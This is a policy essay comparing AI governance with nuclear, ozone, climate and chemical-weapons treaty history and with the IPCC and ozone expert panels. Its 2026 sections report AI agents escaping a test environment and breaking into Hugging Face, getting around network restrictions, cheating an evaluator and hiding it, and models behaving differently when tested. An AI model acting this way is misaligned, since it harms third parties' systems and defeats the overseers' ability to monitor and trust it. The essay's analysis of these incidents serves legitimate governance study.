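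**Who is harmed.** Cold War leaders knew that their own cities were targets, and ozone loss threatened to cause skin cancer in the countries that made most of the chemicals responsible. Much of the damage from greenhouse gases falls on people who emitted little. AI could follow either pattern. A cyberattack may hurt only its targets, but a system that escapes control could hurt its developer's own country as badly as any other. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, warns that equating AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the nuclear arms race so dangerous. Its title compares AI to nuclear winter instead, the slower and wider damage after a nuclear war.

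### Whether ozone is the closer match

AI looks more like the ozone case than the nuclear one in the number and type of producers. A few dozen chemical companies, most of them in rich countries, made nearly all the world's chlorofluorocarbons, and the American company DuPont alone made about a quarter. Businesses everywhere used them. Negotiators could therefore limit production and leave the users to adjust. AI similarly has a handful of frontier developers and an enormous number of users. Its supply chain is even more concentrated. AI Frontiers describes how one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced chips. TSMC relies on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, and Nvidia dominates chip design.

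Cutting production of ozone-depleting chemicals soon cut their use, because refrigerator makers needed a fresh delivery for every batch. But when an AI developer stops training new models, copies of its old ones remain available. The group of AI producers is also less stable. AI Frontiers expects Chinese companies to catch up in chipmaking eventually and cites large-scale smuggling of advanced Nvidia chips into China. Klyman and Piliero observed in 2024 that anyone could download many models just one generation behind the best. Limiting a few companies could hold back the most advanced models, at least for some years, but would do much less about abilities that weaker models already have.

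Ozone is a poor match for AI when it comes to substitutes. Chlorofluorocarbons damaged the ozone layer because of a chemical property unrelated to keeping food cold or making spray cans work, so chemists could replace them with substances that did the same jobs. With AI, the ability that customers pay for is often the same one that makes a model dangerous. A model that is excellent at finding flaws in software will help both the people fixing them and the people breaking in. AI also differs in how countries compete over it, since no country feared that a rival with more chlorofluorocarbons would dominate it.

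Substitution might still work for some narrow dangers. Very few customers need help making a pathogen more infectious, so a developer could remove that ability at little commercial cost if it can do so reliably without making the model worse at legitimate biology. Substitution is least likely to work for automated AI research, because nothing else offers a developer the same advantage. In this respect, AI is closer to climate change in the early 1990s, when alternatives to fossil fuels were good enough for a few uses but far too expensive for the rest.

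### The case against the nuclear comparison

Even so, politicians compare AI to nuclear weapons far more often than to ozone depletion. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that the nuclear comparison has prevailed over dozens of others and is misdirecting AI policy. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China called for "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI. The following year, the US energy secretary described the AI race as "Manhattan Project 2".

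Gibbons compares an American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone, with the head of a frontier developer, who can similarly decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. A nuclear launch kills directly, while the harm from a released model comes later, through the people who misuse it. Gibbons thinks the comparison is useful as a warning against giving one person so much responsibility. The warning seems fair, because CAISI cannot block a release.

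Afina and Lewis object mainly that software is too hard to contain for IAEA-style checks to work. They prefer to borrow from the US Food and Drug Administration, which makes companies test products before selling them, and from the UN's climate science panel. They also wrote in June 2023 that there was "no hard scientific evidence" of an existential and catastrophic risk from AI. That judgement has dated, because the Bletchley Declaration and the intrusions by Anthropic's models have since given the concern some basis beyond speculation, though neither proves that AI threatens human survival.

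*Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence* (McNamara, 2024), written for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, lists some of the same obstacles. Private industry has a much larger role in AI than in nuclear weapons, much of the technology is easy to replicate, and AI affects so much of society that governments would struggle to agree which dangers to tackle first. McNamara adds that scientists who worked on government programmes helped to shape nuclear arms control, whereas many AI experts have a financial stake in the companies they would be regulating.

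McNamara still thinks some ideas from nuclear policy are worth keeping. One is stigma, which shames governments that consider acquiring nuclear weapons outside the NPT and might work the same way against especially dangerous uses of AI. Another is a Cold War strategy called graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, in which one power makes a voluntary concession and keeps pressing others to match it. McNamara suggests that the European Union could go first. The EU is behind in AI, so it has less to lose from a slowdown, but the United States and China might therefore see little reason to match its restraint. Anthropic's pause in releases is a more serious test of the idea because Anthropic is a leading developer.

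Other defenders of the nuclear comparison make modest claims. RSIS's *Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2023), from a school of international studies in Singapore, calls the comparison inexact but finds lessons in how nuclear regulators balanced control with peaceful use. Klyman and Piliero, who think the differences outweigh the similarities, still recommend talks between the United States and China like those between the Cold War superpowers. They also want an AI counterpart to permissive action links (the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon), which each side would want its rival to have.

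### What 43 studies took from nuclear history

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear past. Hatz searched academic databases and the web for research in English and then followed up the reference lists. Each work had to focus on AI's risks or governance, engage with a nuclear case or theory, and make recommendations. They fall into four problem areas:

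- **Early development.** These works study the 1930s and 1940s, including the Baruch Plan, an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. One study concludes that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and that rivals would reject an AI deal with the same flaw. Another points to Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project as a reason not to put off safety work in the belief that a developer can keep its lead secret.
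- **Security and strategy.** Scholars mostly avoid calling AI competition as a whole an arms race, because AI is not a specific weapon. Some adapt deterrence, for instance by proposing that states could discourage a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the necessary data centres.
- **International institutions.** The IAEA is a frequent model here, though most studies stress its limits. Many authors would combine features of several bodies. One study argues that verification could become manageable if it concentrated on chips.
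- **Domestic safety rules.** This newer and more optimistic group looks at the regulation of nuclear power stations. One proposal would make developers show that their risks are below a set threshold, where regulators might otherwise have to prove danger.

Hatz's main finding is that much of this research doesn't need AI and nuclear technology to be closely alike. For example, researchers can use deterrence theory to describe precisely how a standoff over AI would differ from a nuclear one. A failed plan can serve as a warning. Because governments seriously discussed international control of atomic energy after 1945, equally radical ideas for AI are easier to raise today.

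This is a good reason to study nuclear history, but it lends little support to any particular policy. An international monopoly is no more likely to work because politicians once debated one. Selection also favours the comparison, since someone who found no useful lessons in nuclear history would have had few recommendations to offer. And as Hatz acknowledges, history happened only once, so no one can measure the NPT's effect by comparing the Cold War with one that lacked the treaty.

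### The pull of famous successes

People also tend to choose historical comparisons that ended well. Tooze argues that this is why popular parallels are comforting. The superpowers managed the nuclear arms race, for example, so comparing AI to it implies that someone will manage AI too.

A broader sample helps to correct for this. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists 44 attempts to restrict weapons, from ancient Hindu rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. Six attempts failed, including a medieval papal ban on crossbows. Three were short-lived, three collapsed after the Cold War, and the outcome of three is unknown. The other 29, about 70% of those with a known outcome, succeeded at least in part.

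That figure covers only weapons that somebody tried to restrict, so it can look encouraging even though Scharre and Lamberth call arms control "the exception rather than the rule". Many of the successes also required little of states. States have kept weapons off the moon and nuclear weapons off the seabed, but few had much reason to put them there. The record has also worsened since 2022. The survey counted limits on American and Russian nuclear arsenals as a success, but Russia suspended its participation in the last such treaty, New START, in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

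Scharre and Lamberth attribute the pattern to whether states want a restriction and whether they can make it work. States weigh a weapon's military value against its horror. They have largely given up chemical weapons but not nuclear ones, which are far more horrible but also far more useful. A workable restriction needs a clear rule that states can follow and a way to see whether others are complying, and it helps to have few participants. Complete bans have usually lasted better than rules allowing a weapon against some targets but not others, which broke down for both submarines and bombers. Whether a restriction was legally binding seems to have made little difference, and fear that an enemy would respond in kind mattered more.

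If this holds for AI, the White House Accord's lack of legal penalties is a smaller weakness than the secrecy of its audits. The survey is about states, however. Courts can compel companies to keep their promises but can't reliably compel great powers, so law may matter more for AI developers than it has for armies.

The survey covers military uses of AI, and under its conditions the prospects for limiting them are mixed. Governments expect AI to be extremely valuable in war. Banning AI outright would be about as workable as banning industrialization would have been in the late nineteenth century, though states did ban some industrial products, such as exploding bullets. The number of countries involved is more favourable to agreement, because the leading developers are concentrated in the United States and China. The Cold War's two-party treaties benefited from the same concentration, but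 worries about other countries later helped end the limits on missile defences and intermediate-range missiles.

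## How long agreements took and what set them off

Governments have usually taken decades to turn a warning about a dangerous technology into a treaty that limits it. Of the four treaty systems compared here, the ozone system was the quickest, and it came into force more than fourteen years after the warning.

| Danger | Public warning | First global agreement | Main treaty | In force | Years from warning to force |
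|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Hiroshima, 1945 | IAEA, 1957 | NPT, 1968 | 1970 | 25 |
| Ozone loss | Chemists' hypothesis, 1974 | Vienna Convention, 1985 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 1989 | 15 |
| Climate change | Testimony to the US Senate, 1988 | Framework convention, 1992 | Paris Agreement, 2015 | 2016 | 28 |
| Chemical weapons | Gas attacks in the First World War, 1915 | Geneva Protocol, 1925 | Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | 1997 | 82 |

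The totals depend on the starting date. Counting from 1896, when the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that more carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet, would add 92 years to the climate figure. For AI, the count could start in 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good wrote that a machine cleverer than people could design still better machines, and run to the Bletchley Declaration in 2023. The time between a particular shock and the agreement that followed is a better guide to what prompts governments to act.

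### The plan that failed in 1946

The most radical plan for controlling nuclear technology was also one of the earliest. In January 1946, less than six months after Hiroshima, the UN General Assembly used its first resolution to set up a commission on atomic energy. In March, a US government committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international Atomic Development Authority. The authority would run all uranium mining and production of bomb material. It would also research atomic weapons, supply fuel to national power stations and inspect them. The committee did not trust inspectors to police bomb-material plants that governments owned. If the authority alone could run such plants, discovering a national one would be a clear warning.

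People took such a plan seriously for three reasons, according to a study of the period excerpted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*. Many expected atomic bombs to wipe out cities in the next major war. The war they had just lived through had made ordinary politics look like a failure, and atomic scientists were campaigning for the plan.

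On 14 June 1946, the financier Bernard Baruch presented the official American version to the UN commission. He had added penalties for violators and insisted that no country could veto them. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban and destroy atomic weapons and then settle the controls.

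Each proposal put most of the risk on the other side. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory to inspectors and give up its own bomb project while the United States was still armed. Gromyko's required the United States to destroy its bombs with no way to check for the bomb project that the Soviet Union was secretly running. The commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

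This history suggests that even a big shock may not produce an agreement. Fear of the atomic bomb was intense, a detailed plan for controlling it was ready within eight months, and the UN had a body to negotiate it. But the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on which of them should be vulnerable while the plan took effect.

### From the IAEA to the NPT

President Eisenhower proposed a much weaker agency in December 1953, and governments founded it in 1957 as the IAEA, which owned no mines or bomb-material plants. Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, rejects the popular story that the shock of Hiroshima convinced leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Several of the people involved thought the spread was unstoppable. Eisenhower also wanted to make nuclear technology respectable and draw attention away from its military side. In Röhrlich's view,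 governments adopted the instruments they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones available.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought faster results. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a direct communications link between their capitals in June 1963, eight months later. In August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Negotiators had been discussing a test ban since 1958, so the leaders, frightened by the crisis, could build on existing talks. The treaty left out underground tests because the three countries could not agree on inspections.

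The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had less to do with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) than people often assume. Ireland proposed a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958. In 1960, John F. Kennedy warned that 10, 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons within four years, and the UN General Assembly endorsed the Irish idea in 1961. The United States and the Soviet Union did not put forward drafts until 1965, after China had tested its first bomb. The treaty opened for signature in July 1968, nearly six years after the crisis, and took effect in March 1970.

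### Ozone and climate

In June 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published their hypothesis that chlorofluorocarbons would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone there. The United States and a few other countries soon restricted the use of these chemicals in spray cans. International talks began in 1982 and led to the Vienna Convention of March 1985, which committed governments to research and cooperation but not to any cuts.

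In May 1985, a paper by three British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling by about a third each spring. Talks on limiting ozone-depleting chemicals opened in December 1986 and ended with the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, 28 months after the paper. The talks took nine months, but they followed thirteen years of research and argument.

The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol officially left the ozone hole out of their reasoning because scientists had not yet proved what was causing it. Its discovery probably helped mainly by alarming the public and politicians. Governments tightened the treaty in 1990, once the evidence against chlorofluorocarbons was much stronger.

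No single event set off the climate agreements. In June 1988, the NASA scientist James Hansen told the US Senate that global warming had begun, and governments set up a UN climate science panel the same year. They negotiated the framework convention in fifteen months, from February 1991 to May 1992, but it contained no binding national limits on emissions. The Kyoto Protocol came into force more than seven years after it was adopted. A 2009 conference in Copenhagen failed to produce a binding successor, and the Paris Agreement followed in 2015. Floods and heatwaves struck during these years, but they hit different countries at different times, and scientists could rarely attribute any one of them entirely to emissions.

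### What crises led to

The table sets out seven crises, including some from finance, nuclear power and health, and what governments had ready when each one came.

| Crisis | What followed | Delay | What already existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima, 1945 | IAEA | 12 years | No control body |
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | Direct link, partial test ban | 8 and 10 months | Four years of test-ban talks |
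| Three Mile Island reactor accident, 1979 | No treaty | None signed | IAEA |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | Montreal Protocol | 28 months | Vienna Convention |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Treaties on accident warnings and assistance | 5 months | IAEA and its guidelines on both subjects |
| Financial crisis, 2008 | Financial Stability Board, Basel III bank rules | 7 and 27 months | An earlier forum and earlier bank rules |
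| COVID-19, 2020 | Pandemic Agreement | Over 5 years | World Health Organization |

The ozone hole gave governments new evidence of danger. The Cuban crisis made leaders feel how easily they could stumble into a war, though it taught them little new about nuclear weapons. Chernobyl did some of both, because it showed that one country's reactor could contaminate a continent and that its government might keep quiet about it. Leaders acted within months after Cuba and Chernobyl, but mostly agreed on modest measures, such as a communications link and a duty to report accidents. Agreements that restrained the main activity, such as the Montreal Protocol and the bank rules, took over two years even with good preparation.

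Preparation also partly explains why Chernobyl led to treaties and Three Mile Island did not. The American accident released little radiation, but the IAEA afterwards wrote voluntary guidelines on reporting accidents and helping other countries. Negotiators could use these guidelines after Chernobyl, so an accident that leads to no treaty may still help produce a later one.

Some crises lead to little cooperation because governments dispute what happened. When anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, the Soviet government blamed tainted meat. The treaty banning biological weapons, in force since 1975, had no inspectors to settle the matter, and negotiators gave up on an inspection agreement in 2001. COVID-19 caused millions of deaths worldwide, but governments that might have cooperated argued over its origin and competed for vaccines.

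### Whether AI needs a crisis

In the Chatham House paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that rapid progress on global AI rules may become possible only after a crisis. In their view, better summits will not solve the problem. The United States sees no reason to bind itself, since it can regulate its own companies whenever it likes. China cannot accept outside inspection of confidential model weights and training. Most other countries want access to AI more than they want limits on it. A severe shock could change these calculations by making inaction worse for governments than cooperation and by weakening officials who would normally block a deal.

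They do not expect just any crisis to work. The response to the 2008 financial crisis succeeded, they find, because it met four conditions:

- All the major economies suffered at once, so they had similar reasons to cooperate.
- Experts understood how the damage spread and could explain it in shared terms.
- Central banks, finance ministries and international forums already existed.
- Officials had enough emergency authority to act quickly.

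COVID-19 met few of these conditions. The researchers conclude that governments should draft treaties in advance, agree on "red lines" that would trigger a response, and give AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies. They offer as a model the 2016 amendment to the Montreal Protocol that phases down hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced some ozone-destroying chemicals but are powerful greenhouse gases. American officials had drafted the phase-down years before other governments were ready to adopt it.

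The advice is sound, but the evidence that a crisis is necessary is weaker. The researchers chose their three main cases (finance, COVID-19 and a 2017 cyberattack called WannaCry) to show different kinds of response, so the cases cannot be used to estimate how often crises lead to agreements. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers within a day, and British officials reformed their emergency arrangements afterwards. But the researchers say it led to little international governance, and the UN norms they connect with it date from 2015, before the attack. Neither the hydrofluorocarbon amendment nor the 1992 climate convention needed a crisis, although the convention's weakness supports the view that governments avoid costly limits unless they are forced to accept them.

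A more serious problem with relying on an AI crisis is that it would have to be bad enough to change the minds of leaders in Washington and Beijing but mild enough for people to recover and write rules. Nobody can be confident that a crisis would meet both conditions. The superpowers had seventeen years between Hiroshima and the Cuban crisis to learn how dangerous their rivalry was. If an AI system escaped control and spread copies of itself, governments might have no second chance. A smaller disaster could also push governments away from cooperation, for instance by convincing each side that it needed stronger AI to defend itself against the other.

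Chatham House's researchers would reply that they want governments to prepare for a crisis, not to have one. They warn that governments that wait for a crisis without preparing will get badly designed rules. This answers the charge of recklessness, but it still leaves the world unprotected if the first serious accident is too destructive to recover from. Drafting the limits early makes sense on either view, but delaying their adoption until a disaster makes them popular is a gamble.

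### The events of 2026

The second half of 2026 is a small test of these ideas. Some institutions were in place before the main incidents. The UN's new 40-member scientific panel on AI warned in June that AI could do catastrophic damage, with or without a malicious person behind it, according to UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'*. At the UN's Geneva dialogue on 6 and 7 July, 111 of the participating countries had never before joined a discussion on AI.

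On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and at least one other company. Sam Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and OpenAI paused training its models, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The letter's website lists 1,171 signatories, though Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) gives a slightly higher number. The signatories include Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for deliberately pacing automated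 AI development, but they did not ask for a pause. They warned that automated research could push AI's abilities beyond anyone's understanding or control, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone.

John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed partly to help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Common knowledge is valuable in the stag hunt because a player holds back only if it expects the others to do the same. But the letter could show only that many people inside rival companies shared a worry, not that any of the companies would act on it. Those companies were also mostly American.

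The companies' leaders went further a few days after the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for slower development. Elon Musk, Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed it within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). David Sacks challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he said, their call was either an attempt to shape regulation in their own favour or an election tactic. Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

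The White House Accord followed on 29 September, 70 days after OpenAI's disclosure, and the Paris Call on 9 November, 111 days after it. Both came faster than the Chernobyl treaties, which took 153 days, but those treaties were binding. The summer's incidents clearly influenced the White House Accord, since its signatories promised to stop models from hacking systems in unintended ways. There were other influences too. Congressional elections were approaching, data centres had become unpopular, and Berkowitz suggests that companies may have embraced safety to avoid a harsher crackdown.

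Judged by Chatham House's four conditions, the summer's incidents were a poor trigger for a global deal. They hurt American companies, and Berkowitz saw no similar alarm in China. Industry leaders also disagreed about what the incidents meant. The heads of Nvidia and Meta still wanted to continue at full speed, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). The White House had the authority to demand more but preferred a voluntary accord. The result was quick promises on narrow points and no shared limit, as the historical cases would suggest.

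### A global framework within a year

On 16 September, António Guterres warned that isolated voluntary pauses that nobody could verify would not solve the problem (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). On 23 November, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, he called on governments to begin talks on a global framework for managing AI risks. He wanted them to develop it within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)).

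The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot afford them, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, wanted small states to be able to cut off a company's models in an emergency. In a video message to the summit, Emmanuel Macron argued that companies should have to accept the Paris Call's principles before selling AI in a country's market, which would give importing countries some leverage over them. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to carry the proposal forward.

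Guterres's one-year deadline is short but not implausible. Governments negotiated the Montreal Protocol in nine months and the 1992 climate convention in fifteen. The Montreal Protocol, however, added limits to an existing convention, and there is no such treaty for frontier AI. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is open to countries outside Europe, but it deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The deadline therefore looks more realistic for an agreement like the climate convention, with common aims and regular meetings, than for limits on what developers may build.

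Even a year is a long time in AI. Amodei warned in September that AI agents could take over the entire internet in as little as six months, by mid-March 2027. That was his earliest date rather than a forecast, but it falls eight months before Guterres's deadline. METR calculated from Anthropic's figures that progress had sped up to 1.97 times the earlier rate. At that speed, the 28 months from the ozone-hole paper to the Montreal Protocol would contain about four and a half years of AI progress at the earlier rate. Shantanu Jain of OpenAI wrote in a comment on the employee letter that AI had taken only four years to go from first showing people that it understood language to superhuman skill in software engineering. Negotiators who began with today's models in mind could finish with rules for systems no longer in use, unless the treaty let them revise its limits without starting again.

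## Establishing shared facts about the danger

Governments can revise a treaty's limits only if they broadly agree that the danger has changed. Climate and ozone negotiators rely on standing groups of experts who review the research. AI now has two such groups, one that writes an international report governments commissioned at Bletchley and a UN panel that first met in March 2026. Both publish much faster than the climate panel, but governments have much less of a stake in their reports.

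### How the climate panel works

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does no research of its own. Its authors assess published studies, and governments then approve what they have written. The rules of the IPCC (2018) and the IPCC's *Preparing Reports* describe the main steps:

1. Experts draft an outline at a scoping meeting, and member governments approve it.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. The panel's bureau, a group of scientists whom the governments elect, chooses among them.
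3. The authors write a first draft, and outside experts comment on it. Anyone with relevant expertise can volunteer.
4. The authors write a second draft and a short summary for policymakers. Governments and experts review both at the same time. Each chapter has at least two review editors, who check that the authors have considered every comment.
5. Governments approve the summary line by line and accept the full report as a whole.

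For the 2021 report on the physics of climate change, 234 authors addressed more than 78,000 comments. In ECO Magazine, a lead author of the 2019 report on climate change and land described the final step, government approval of the summary, as gruelling. Delegates from the 195 member governments had five days, with a sixth in reserve, to agree on every word of about 40 pages. (The United States announced in January 2026 that it was leaving the IPCC.) Governments do not negotiate the wording of the full report. After they accept it, authors can make only minor corrections and changes that keep it consistent with the summary, according to an IPCC fact sheet (2024).

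Some governments use the approval process to weaken the summary. In 2014 they removed charts that grouped countries' emissions by income. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* reported that the United States, China and Saudi Arabia were among those that weakened the 2023 summary. But the full report usually still contains what they cut, and a government that has approved a sentence can't easily dispute it later. A study led by Katharine Mach found that summaries grew by 17% to 53% during approval, so delegates added more than they deleted.

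The IPCC's first report, in 1990, gave negotiators the scientific basis for the 1992 climate convention. Its 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming helped persuade many governments to adopt net-zero targets. CarbonCopy's *Between urgency and inclusion* credits the IPCC's latest reports with helping to create a fund for vulnerable countries that suffer climate damage. But governments have also ignored the IPCC, and shared facts have not been enough when acting on them was expensive. At UN talks in December 2018, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait blocked a statement welcoming the 1.5°C report, and global emissions were about 50% higher in 2019 than in 1990.

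The IPCC's last full assessment cycle ran from October 2015 to July 2023. Governments have failed at five meetings in a row to agree whether the next main reports should come out before or after a 2028 review of progress on climate targets, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC frustrating and disappointing meeting leaves AR7 timeline in deadlock*. One participant told Carbon Brief that most of the resistance to the earlier date came from Saudi Arabia, China and India. Governments also rejected a proposal to replace the assessment with a series of shorter reports.

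### How the ozone panels work

The Montreal Protocol ties its experts more closely to decisions. Its parties must review their limits at least every four years and convene expert panels at least a year before each review. One panel covers the atmosphere, one covers effects on health and the environment, and one covers technology and economics. All three report to the parties, who argue over how to respond to the findings but don't negotiate the reports' wording.

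The technology panel, the most unusual of the three, has many engineers from industry on its committees. For each use of a chemical, the committees judge whether a substitute works, what it costs and how soon companies could adopt it. They report every year and advise on countries' requests for exemptions. A government considering a tighter limit therefore learns both how much damage the chemical does and whether its factories could manage without it.

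The first assessments by the Montreal Protocol's expert panels, in 1989, helped governments agree in 1990 to end production of chlorofluorocarbons in rich countries by 2000. After the next round of assessments, governments moved the date forward to 1996. They were more willing to override the technology panel when farmers objected. Rich countries were due to phase out the pesticide methyl bromide by 2005, and the panel's specialists had identified alternatives for most uses. The United States and several other countries still obtained exemptions for thousands of tonnes a year, for crops such as strawberries and tomatoes.

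AI has no equivalent of the technology panel. Such a panel could judge whether developers can remove a model's knowledge of dangerous pathogens without making it worse at ordinary biology, or what it would cost to protect model weights from a foreign intelligence service. The closest thing is a November 2025 update to the International AI Safety Report. It reviewed safeguards and companies' risk management, but there was no treaty whose limits it could help set. According to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, the number of companies with risk management frameworks more than doubled that year, but nobody knew how well the frameworks worked.

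### Two bodies for AI

Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the second full edition of the report that governments requested at Bletchley. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, is a Canadian computer scientist and a pioneer of modern AI. He and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which published a preliminary report in July.

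| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Summarise evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, its risks and its safeguards | Summarise research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, excluding military uses |
| Members | Over 100 experts, with advisers from 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity until February 2029, including two Americans and two Chinese |
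| Who approves the text | The experts | The experts |
| Timetable | Roughly yearly, with updates in between | Yearly, with briefs on pressing issues |
| Main output | Full reports in January 2025 and February 2026, two updates in late 2025 | Preliminary report in July 2026, first brief in September 2026, full report due in 2027 |
| United States | Backed the first edition but not the second | Voted against appointing the members |
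| China | Nominated an adviser | Voted in favour |

The UN General Assembly appointed the members of its scientific panel on artificial intelligence by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the American representative called the panel a "significant overreach" and objected to UN involvement in technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted for the panel, as did Russia.

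China supported the panel but had different priorities, and its representative asked the panel to treat capacity-building (help for countries that lack AI skills and infrastructure) as a "core issue". *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, published in China by the World Internet Conference (2025), also puts the UN at the centre of AI safety. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, one of the paper's two leaders, represented China on the first International AI Safety Report. Chinese experts are willing to discuss the danger, but voting for a panel doesn't commit the Chinese government to accepting its findings.

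Neither AI body needs governments to approve its wording, which is the main reason they can publish quickly. Developing countries wanted governments to have some say in how the UN panel was run, but rich countries strongly opposed this, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The resolution that set up the panel left its working rules vague, and Britain urged the members to agree on and publish rules for using evidence and handling disagreements. Independence protects the panel's findings from the kind of editing that IPCC summaries go through, but it also means that no government has accepted those findings as its own. This is a serious weakness in a race between the United States and China, because each side needs to know that the other takes the danger seriously.

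Bengio helps to lead both bodies, and the UN panel's preliminary report repeatedly cites the International AI Safety Report, including on how far public safety depends on developers' goodwill. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two groups that had worked separately.

### Evidence that companies hold

Much of the evidence for climate change is public. Scientists have measured carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa in Hawaii since 1958, and a sceptical government can take its own readings. Nobody outside an AI company can do the same with an unreleased model, and companies produced 91% of the notable AI models of 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that developers largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mainly see the results developers choose to share.

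The first brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, published on 21 September 2026, shows how much the panel depends on companies' disclosures. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* covers the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. It reports that between May and July, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. To reconstruct these events, the panel relied on what the two companies disclosed, an investigation by METR and wider research. The panel also noted that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every new pattern.

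Public counts of AI incidents are not enough to establish shared facts about the danger. The World Internet Conference report cites a rise from about 400 documented incidents in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024. The OECD compiles those figures from news coverage, so they partly measure how much journalists write about AI, and they miss incidents that companies don't disclose.

Companies' risk reports help more. Anthropic's reports give outsiders a written argument to criticise, and METR has reviewed parts of them using non-public information. But each developer decides what its report covers, and readers can't easily compare companies. The Paris Call's signers promised a standard format for test results, which would make comparison easier if they keep that promise.

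The ozone panels faced a similar problem, because chemical companies and their customers knew most about the substitutes. The panels recruited those companies' engineers to get this knowledge, at some risk of bias. Four of the 40 members of the UN's AI panel work mainly for large American technology companies, and the Council on Foreign Relations article questions whether the panel can stay free of the industry's influence. The panel may be exposed to that influence without gaining the companies' knowledge. Its members serve as individuals, and its mandate is to assess existing research, so companies have no duty to give it internal data. A technical committee with a right to confidential test results would have a better reason to accept some conflicts of interest.

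AI would still be harder to measure than carbon dioxide if evaluators had more access. The panel warns that models can sometimes detect when they are being tested and behave differently, so even an evaluator with all of a company's results could be misled about how a model will act in ordinary use.

### Reports on models that are already out of date

The UN panel calls the timing problem an "evidence dilemma" because policymakers need evidence before they act, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. Its preliminary report cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading AI systems could complete doubled every four to seven months. At those rates, the tasks become roughly three to eight times as long in a year. Over a six-and-a-half-year IPCC assessment cycle, even the slower rate would mean tasks more than 2,000 times as long. Few trends continue that long,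 so this is not a forecast, but it shows why nobody proposes to copy that timetable.

Even the panel's report was soon out of date. According to the report, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, had risen from 8% to 45% in 16 months. In November, four months after the report came out, Anthropic announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% using tools.

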